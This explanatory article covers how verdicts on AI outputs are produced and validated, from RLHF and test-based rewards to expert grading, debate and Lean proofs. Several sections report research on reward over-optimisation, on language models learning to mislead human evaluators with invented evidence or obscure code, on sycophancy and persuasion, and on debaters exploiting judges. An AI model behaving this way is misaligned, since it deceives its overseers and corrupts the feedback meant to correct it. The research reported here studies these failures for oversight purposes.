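# Human judgement in AI training and evaluation: where feedback can be validated and where it cannot

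## What it means to check an AI system's output

Developers train and test AI systems using verdicts on their outputs, and researchers and buyers compare systems by the resulting scores. A verdict is a judgement that an answer, a summary or a piece of code is right or wrong, or better than another. It can come from a person, a program, a second AI system or the system that produced the output. All four make mistakes, so feedback counts as validated only when there is evidence that the verdicts match what people wanted from the task. Such evidence is far easier to get for an arithmetic problem than for a business plan.

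### The feedback loop

Suppose a developer asks a language model, a program that produces text and computer code, to fix a bug in a hotel's booking page. The page charges guests for one night too few when a stay runs past the end of a month. In training, the model typically produces several candidate fixes, say eight. In the simplest case, a set of tests then runs each candidate on a few stays whose price the developer has already worked out, and returns 1 if every price is right and 0 otherwise. This number is the reward, which training pushes the model to increase. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the eight candidates earn a 1, it adjusts the model to make fixes like those three more likely and fixes like the other five less likely. The process then repeats. Training of this kind can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of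 times, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Evaluation shares the first two steps, in which the model produces fixes and something judges them. The model then stays unchanged, and the verdicts are combined into a score of three out of eight, or 37.5%.

A wrong verdict therefore does more harm in training, where it changes the model, than in evaluation, where it makes a number inaccurate and someone can correct it later. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, notes that GRPO (group relative policy optimization, the group-comparison method just described) amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistaken passes. The method also needs differences within the group, so if all eight fixes get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the request. This happens often, even when the verdicts are correct.

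### Four sources of verdicts

A human judge, such as a software engineer, could read the eight fixes and accept or reject each one. A checker, a program that passes or fails an output by fixed rules, could run the tests. A model judge, a language model that developers ask to rate or compare outputs, could read the code and grade it. Or the model that wrote the fixes could judge its own work, for instance by treating as correct the answer it produces most often or the one in which it has the most statistical confidence.

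| Source | Cost of one verdict | Speed | What it can observe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | Dollars; far more for expert work | Minutes to hours | Anything the person reads, opens or tries out, including whether the output serves its purpose | Judges disagree, miss errors, and favour long or flattering answers |
| Checker | Almost nothing, once someone has written it | Often seconds | Only what its rules test | Passes wrong outputs that the tests miss; fails right ones in an unexpected form |
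| Model judge | Often under a cent | Seconds | The text and files in its prompt | Inconsistent marks; systematic leanings, including towards its own outputs |
| The model itself | Little beyond the cost of the answers | Seconds | Its own answers and their probabilities | Confirms errors that it makes consistently |

Human judgement costs far more than a model's. Lambert estimates in the lecture slides *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that one piece of human preference data costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a verdict from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Having a person judge professional work costs much more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI's researchers built from real tasks in 44 occupations. An expert needed on average 404 minutes, worth $361, to do a task, and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's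 attempt at it. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but this advantage shrank to 1.12 times once the researchers added the time for an expert to review the result and to redo the whole task whenever the expert did not prefer the model's version.

Lambert's slides repeat a rule of thumb from the field that human verdicts are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model verdicts are consistent but biased in ways that are hard to spot. "Little" is relative, since Lambert's textbook lists human biases that include preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with whoever asked.

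Two training methods use the first two sources. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judges. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in a statistical survey. Developers first train the model on good answers that people have written. Next they ask people which of two or more answers to the same request is better, since people often find it much easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. They then use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer (the next section gives its formula). Finally, they train the first model to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. People never see most of the outputs that this last step rewards, so the model learns from predictions of their judgements.

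Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model got there. For code, the checker runs tests. Lambert was on the team that coined the term in 2024, after first planning to call the rewards "ground truth". "Verifiable" covers more cases. Many different programs can fix the booking page, so there is no single true answer to compare them with, but there are tests that any good fix should pass. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully, and models of this type still go through a good deal of RLHF.

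### Error rates

A verdict of pass or fail can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong output that passes, and a false negative is a right output that fails. Suppose the model has written 200 fixes for the booking page, of which 40 really work, and the tests sort them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Fixes that work (40) | Fixes that do not work (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 | 32 false positives |
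| Failed | 4 false negatives | 128 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that pass, here 36 out of 40, or 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that pass, here 32 out of 160, or 0.20. Youden's index, J, is the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0.70 for these tests. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that passes everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its J is 0, the same as a coin toss. A negative J means the checker passes wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use J to predict whether training on a faulty checker helps or harms a model.

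J measures only the checker, so it can be high even when many of the outputs that pass are wrong. In the table, 68 fixes passed and 32 of them (47%) do not work, even though the checker has a J of 0.70, because the model wrote four bad fixes for every good one. With 100 good and 100 bad fixes, a checker with the same error rates would pass 90 good ones and 20 bad ones, so only 18% of the passes would be wrong. A checker that does well on easy requests can therefore let through mostly bad outputs on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

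The error rates also tend to rise on hard requests. Rad and colleagues point out that tests cover only some of the cases that matter and that a checker may not recognise an unusual solution as correct. They expect tests to cover less as coding problems get harder, and models increasingly write the tests. Weak tests can still help separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on real test suites that accept some incorrect solutions, places the average J of such suites well above 0.

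Someone also had to find out which 40 fixes worked. The tests cannot fill in that column of the table, because their verdicts are what is being checked. People usually fill it in by auditing a sample of outputs, which means examining them more carefully than the checker does. When the checker is a person, it is less obvious who could do the audit.

### Agreement and correctness

When researchers have no independent answer to check verdicts against, they often measure how much judges agree with each other. In measurement science, this agreement is called reliability, and it is distinct from validity, the degree to which the verdicts measure the right thing.

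Reviewers can all agree on an answer and still be wrong about it. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in 2026, describes a government chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a benefit but leaves out the application deadline. Suppose five reviewers are told to mark an answer as correct if it states the eligibility rules accurately. All five pass it, so agreement is 100%, but a citizen who follows the advice misses the deadline. A sixth reviewer who failed the answer would be the only one to get it right, but would lower the agreement. Adding more reviewers with the same instruction would not help.

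High agreement is weak evidence of validity, but low agreement is more informative because it limits how valid the judgements can be. In the GDPval study, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer, at most one of the two experts can be right in the other 29%, so their average accuracy is at most 85.5% and could be much lower. The researchers also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. This is close to the rate between experts, but it doesn't measure accuracy either, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

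The ceiling makes sense only if a right answer exists. Tallam argues that disagreement sometimes means there isn't one yet, because the request was ambiguous or the reviewers valued different things. Averaging their marks then discards the disagreement, which was the most useful thing they found.

*Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the error in a reward into noise, which averages out to zero, and bias, which does not. Noise makes training less efficient. Bias is worse because a model can learn to exploit it, raising the reward while the real quality falls. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind reduces the noise but not the bias.

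### When checking is easier than producing

Feedback is practical only if checking work takes less effort than doing it, and for some tasks it takes much less. The AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples in a 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a completed grid at a glance. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them. An essay full of factual claims may even take longer to verify than to write, and a new diet that can be proposed in one line takes years to test.

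Wei's Instagram example is less convincing than some of his others. He says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, though it took engineers years to build. A visitor can see that the photographs load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, which is also part of whether it works.

People can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition problem, and good tests save people from reading code line by line. Preparing these takes effort, but they can be reused for every candidate the model produces, which suits training because it needs a great many verdicts. The expert reviews in GDPval show that ordinary professional work is much harder to check. Reviewing a task took about a quarter of the time needed to do it, but that was still nearly two hours.

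Wei builds a general claim on this, which he calls the "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible;
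- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

The booking bug does well on this list, since even fixes can be ranked if the reward is the share of tests each one passes. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar claim in November 2025. In the version Willison (2025) quotes, a model can practise a task if the environment lets it start new attempts, make many of them and be rewarded for them.

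"Law" seems too strong for the evidence in Wei's post. He notes that most benchmarks (standard tests) proposed for AI have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. He also gives no way to measure verifiability, so "proportional" can only be loose. The claim is plausible as a rough account of where progress has been quick, and Zhou and colleagues draw the same contrast between games, code and mathematics on one side and video and 3D scenes on the other.

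Agreement, the first property on Wei's list, can also be present without validity, the fourth. The five reviewers of the benefits chatbot agreed with one another, but their judgements were not valid.

### Who decides what counts as success

A test for the booking page might state that a guest who arrives on 30 January and leaves on 2 February owes for three nights. A person, not the program that runs the test, decided this, as well as which other stays to test and whether to test late departures at all. Such decisions make up the specification, the written or coded statement of what counts as success. In a blog post on verification, Alperen Keles asks whether two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system, and suggests that the facts a machine checks depend on the person who chose them.

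People also often keep part of the decision for themselves. Zhou and colleagues observe that a developer may reject a fix that passes every test if it makes the code hard to maintain or doesn't serve the product's purpose. They would have programs check whatever people can formalise and leave final acceptance to a person.

The other two sources also rest on human decisions. Someone writes the instructions for a model judge, and someone has to compare its marks with human ones before relying on them. When a model grades itself by majority vote, a person has chosen the problems and decided to count the most frequent answer as correct.

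Reviewers don't have the authority to make some of these decisions. If they split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or suggest a repair first, they are disagreeing about company policy. Tallam thinks the company has to settle the question, and that it would be abdicating its responsibility if it left the answer to a majority vote among hired labellers.

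## How human verdicts are used, and how far they can be relied on

RLHF trains a language model on a reward model's predictions of human judgements, so it can go wrong if those predictions are inaccurate or if the judgements themselves are mistaken.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a guest complains that the booking page overcharged her, and a language model drafts two replies, A and B. A hundred judges read both, and 73 prefer A. RLHF usually turns such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a hidden score, r, and assumes that the split between judges depends only on the difference between the two scores:

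P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A probability of 73% requires a score difference of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. A difference of 2 would mean that 88% of judges prefer A, and a difference of 3 would mean 95%.

Liu and colleagues point out that only the differences between scores carry information. Adding ten points to both replies' scores changes none of the predictions, so a high score doesn't mean that a reply is good. If both replies misstate the hotel's refund policy, one of them is still ranked higher.

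A developer cannot put every pair of replies to a hundred people, so the reward model has to generalise from the pairs that judges did compare. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to assign the highest possible probability to the judges' choices. For the two replies above, the average penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to each judge's choice) is 0.69 if the reward model scores them equally. It is lowest, at 0.58, if the model scores A 0.99 higher than B, which reproduces the judges' 73 to 27 split. If the gap is 3, the penalty rises to 0.86, because the model then gives a low probability to the choices of the 27 judges who preferred B.

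The fit cannot show why the judges chose as they did. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward any of these qualities.

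In the last step, the developer trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − τ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Suppose the starting model writes only replies A and B, each half the time. With τ at 1, the best policy writes A 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of judges who preferred A. With τ at 0.5 it writes A 88% of the time, and with τ at 0.1, more than 99.9%. A weak penalty can therefore lead the model to write A almost every time, even though 27 judges in 100 didn't prefer it.

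### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those the judges compared, but training moves the language model's outputs away from those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised a language model against these smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

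Their curves have a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the language model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model, the gain in the gold score is roughly

d × (α − βd)

Here α is how quickly quality improves at the start, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the second term is β times the logarithm of d, so the decline is more gradual.

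Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the peak gold score. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. A developer can't tell from the reward model's score alone that the peak has passed, and needs fresh verdicts on the current outputs of the model being trained to find out.

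In this experiment, the gold model was right by definition, so the curve shows the gap between a reward model and its judges but does not include any mistakes the judges make.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Developers often estimate those mistakes by giving the same comparisons to several people. Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The people who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group agreed about 77% of the time.

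To get from agreement to accuracy, suppose that one of the two answers really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree 73% of the time, a is about 0.84. (The equation has a second solution, 0.16, so even here someone has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

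The formula's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose the right answer is obvious in 46% of the comparisons, and both judges toss a coin for the rest. They would again agree 73% of the time, because they agree on all the easy comparisons and half of the hard ones. But their accuracy would also be 73%, 11 points below what the formula suggests. The formula overestimates accuracy here because both judges' errors fall on the same hard comparisons, even though neither judge is biased or copying the other. Real judges' errors seem likely to be concentrated in a similar way.

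A shared bias is worse, because checking whether judges agree won't expose it. Like the five reviewers of the benefits chatbot, two judges who always choose the longer answer agree every time, whether the longer answer is better in 90% of cases or 10%.

The same formula applies when there is no right answer and people differ only in taste. If 73% of people prefer reply A to reply B, two people picked at random will agree 61% of the time. For two people to agree 73% of the time, about 84% must prefer the same reply. Judges who are sometimes wrong can therefore produce the same data as judges who want different things, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases the same way.

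### Expert comparisons in GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is a careful attempt to get good human verdicts on tasks without an answer key. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals to write tasks based on their own work. These professionals had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Other people reviewed each task at least three times. The researchers published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used these for the main human comparisons.

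In each comparison, an expert from the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing. For each task, the researchers collected three attempts from every model and had three experts grade each attempt against a human professional's version. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

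The reported 71% agreement between experts includes half credit for pairs in which one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie. An expert's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, averaged over pairs. On this measure, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts. The upper limit of roughly 85% on the experts' average accuracy still holds if accuracy is scored with the same half credit.

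The gap in accuracy between the experts and the grader may also be larger than the five-point gap in agreement. If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. A grader that agreed with them 65.7% of the time would be right only about 74% of the time. These estimates depend on the questionable assumption of independent errors, but they show how noise in the experts' judgements can make a less accurate grader look similar to them.

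A comparison also shows only which piece of work an expert prefers, not whether either is fit to use. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, and in about 23% they preferred GPT-5's version. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues later reported roughly 74% for the top model in a conference poster. That is a large improvement by experts' preferences, but these combine accuracy with qualities such as layout, on which Claude did especially well.

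### Judges misled by the model they are training

If people approve some wrong answers, a model trained on their approval may learn to produce more such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answer, and another to solve programming problems. Human evaluators, who earned more money for correct verdicts, then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and could read the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) long. For each program, they had ten minutes and could run it on their own test cases.

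For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
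| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. According to Wen and colleagues, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, and some of the wrong programs passed all of them. This last result is less surprising given that the models were rewarded in training for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, a reward the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

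In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the question-answering result. They inspected the code and found that it shortened the stories so much during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. Under those conditions, the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, but plausible-sounding arguments would still earn a reward.

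They reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they left out the same text as before but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward hacking did not return. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the original reward hacking seems to have also depended on something else in the set-up.

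Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They found truncated prompts in the programming task too, in roughly a third of cases, but didn't test how much this mattered. They still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the original study remains evidence that people can be fooled in this way, though it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead them.

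### Length, confidence and persuasion

A model can win unearned approval without inventing evidence. Wen and colleagues cite separate studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, verbose or sycophantic, meaning they flattered the reader or agreed with the reader's views. They also cite an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model fitted to upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The trained model's answers became longer and worse. Wen and colleagues note a weakness in the sycophancy study. In the part with human participants, the researchers had explicitly told the model to deceive the participants.

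Research on persuasion offers more recent evidence on why long answers work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had an average of eight paid hours to prepare.

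The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation predicted most of the differences in persuasion (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor (R² = 0.75). Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false (r = 0.05). The AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, so emphatic wording didn't explain its advantage.

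The experts in this study tried to persuade survey participants. Changing an opinion about policy is different from judging a piece of work, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of auditors as a risk but don't test it. Still, if readers can't distinguish true claims from false ones in a conversation, they probably can't do so reliably when rating a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject.

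When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline is little help to developers, because they collect verdicts as soon as judges finish reading. Limiting how much a model can write might help more, though it would also penalise answers that need to be long.

### Verdicts anchored by a suggestion

Developers and researchers often save effort by having a model propose a label that a person then confirms or corrects. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Some received no suggestions, while others saw suggested labels as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three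 of them chose it.

Workers in the main experiment took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with about 54 without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers felt more confident with the help and mostly liked it. They adopted the suggested labels often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. They failed simple comprehension checks at about the same rate with or without suggestions, so they hadn't simply stopped reading.

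Evaluating a model against labels it helped produce is circular. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A developer could easily mistake that increase for independent confirmation by humans.

The study shows that the assisted labels were no longer independent of the model. It can't establish that they were less accurate, because the task was subjective and unassisted workers showed only low to medium agreement. A simple precaution is to have people label at least some items before they see any suggestion.

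### When there is more work than people can review

Independent judgement takes time that reviewers increasingly lack. GDPval's reviews averaged 109 minutes and $86 each. At that rate, judging a group of eight attempts at one task would take an expert about 14.5 hours and cost nearly $700. This is why RLHF uses predicted verdicts in training. Outside training, the people who receive a model's work have to review it or accept it unread.

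Software companies are already making this choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.) By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

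The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a review with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which ones did.

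He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The share of pull requests that reviewers accepted also changed little, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the reviewers themselves had changed. These coarse measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain a year later, either of which might lead a maintainer to reject code that passes every test. He and colleagues don't rule out such problems.

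*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds was about the same, but AI-written changes took around 20% longer to get from first review to merging. AI-written code doesn't seem to need less human attention per change in either case, and there is far more of it.

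### Helping people judge

The usual response to these problems is to give human judges help from models. A second model can point out flaws, or two models can argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models' written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code. The models also reported problems that weren't there, so people still had to check the critiques.

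*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court cases in which a creditor seeks to win a debt claim because the debtor never responded. Reviewers have to check requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. Assistance helped most on requirements where the assistant alone was much more accurate than unaided people. Assisted reviewers also outperformed unaided ones by more than the assistant alone did, so they were adding something of their own. Recall (the share of relevant cases that reviewers caught) held steady or improved on six of the seven requirements but fell on the other.

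People in the anchoring experiment also received suggestions from a model, but the results may have differed because of what they could check. A reviewer can look up an address in the case file, whereas the crowdworkers could only compare the suggested theme with their own reading of an excerpt. If so, assistance is most useful when it directs people to something they can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a similar idea by having models reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify.

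Debate has a longer and more mixed record. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a person could spot a lie more easily if an equally capable opponent pointed it out. In the first experiments, on reading comprehension, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In later experiments, debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, because they could quote the relevant passages. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who read a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question without one.

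The newest large experiment gives debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of these judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The study collected 507 human judgements across several experiments.

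A comparison group consulted a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true. This group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the adviser did not help. This setup is also the closest to ordinary RLHF, in which a model presents its own answer and nobody argues against it.

The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In a group that size, 53 correct answers are statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no real evidence of an effect.

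Combining judges helped more. When groups of people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier. In some panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Results were less consistent when language models did the judging. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but apparently made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse.

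These experiments tested people on debates between models that had not been trained to win them. Such training could make debate work better or worse. Carro and colleagues cite one study from 2026 in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from a model, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but in all four games the overseers succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

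## What programs can check, and what a passed check leaves out

A checking program applies the same rules no matter how many answers it has already checked, or how long or confident an answer is. But it tests only what its rules cover, so a pass from one checker can establish far more than a pass from another. A proof that passes a formal proof checker is almost certainly valid, while a script that inspects a computer's files may pass work that the user would reject.

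### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions, the axioms (the assumptions that mathematics starts from) and earlier results. Someone should still check which axioms a proof uses, because Lean lets the proof's author add new ones. Apart from that, a proof that passes is about as certain as mathematics gets, regardless of its length or whether a person or a model wrote it.

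An ordinary written proof is much harder to check because it has no answer key. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and says the attempts are hard to verify without expert review, even though the mathematicians who set the problems already had solutions.

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement being proved means what its author intended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a hotel's booking page charges for the right number of nights. She defines that number as the departure day of the month minus the arrival day, using the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Because there are no negative natural numbers, Lean gives 0 when a larger one is subtracted from a smaller one. For a guest who arrives on 30 January and leaves on 2 February, her formula gives 2 − 30 = 0 nights. Lean would accept a proof that the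 page always charges for this number of nights, and the guest would stay for free. The proof would be valid, so a person has to notice the mistake in the definition.

Definitions are harder to get right in research. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. A formal version has to define what counts as one step of an algorithm. A machine that could multiply arbitrarily long numbers in a single step could solve these puzzles quickly, so a careless definition would make the hypothesis false for an uninteresting reason. This example illustrates the risk and isn't a criticism of OpenAI's version. OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the written one, but the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis,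 will still check the result.

A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model spent about 88 hours developing the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean has checked only the proof in the code, and mathematicians who read the paper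 to learn how the proof works are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

A passed check also doesn't show whether a result is new or whether the paper presenting it credits the right people. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Experts who read the accompanying paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

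### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the repository. To check whether one of these results is true, a reader can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions, whereas someone has to follow the whole argument for the results without Lean proofs.

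OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean is good at catching this type of error because it would reject a step that needed the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and some of the changes corrected the statements of results as well as their proofs. Infobae's report credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's claim that it found them in an internal audit.

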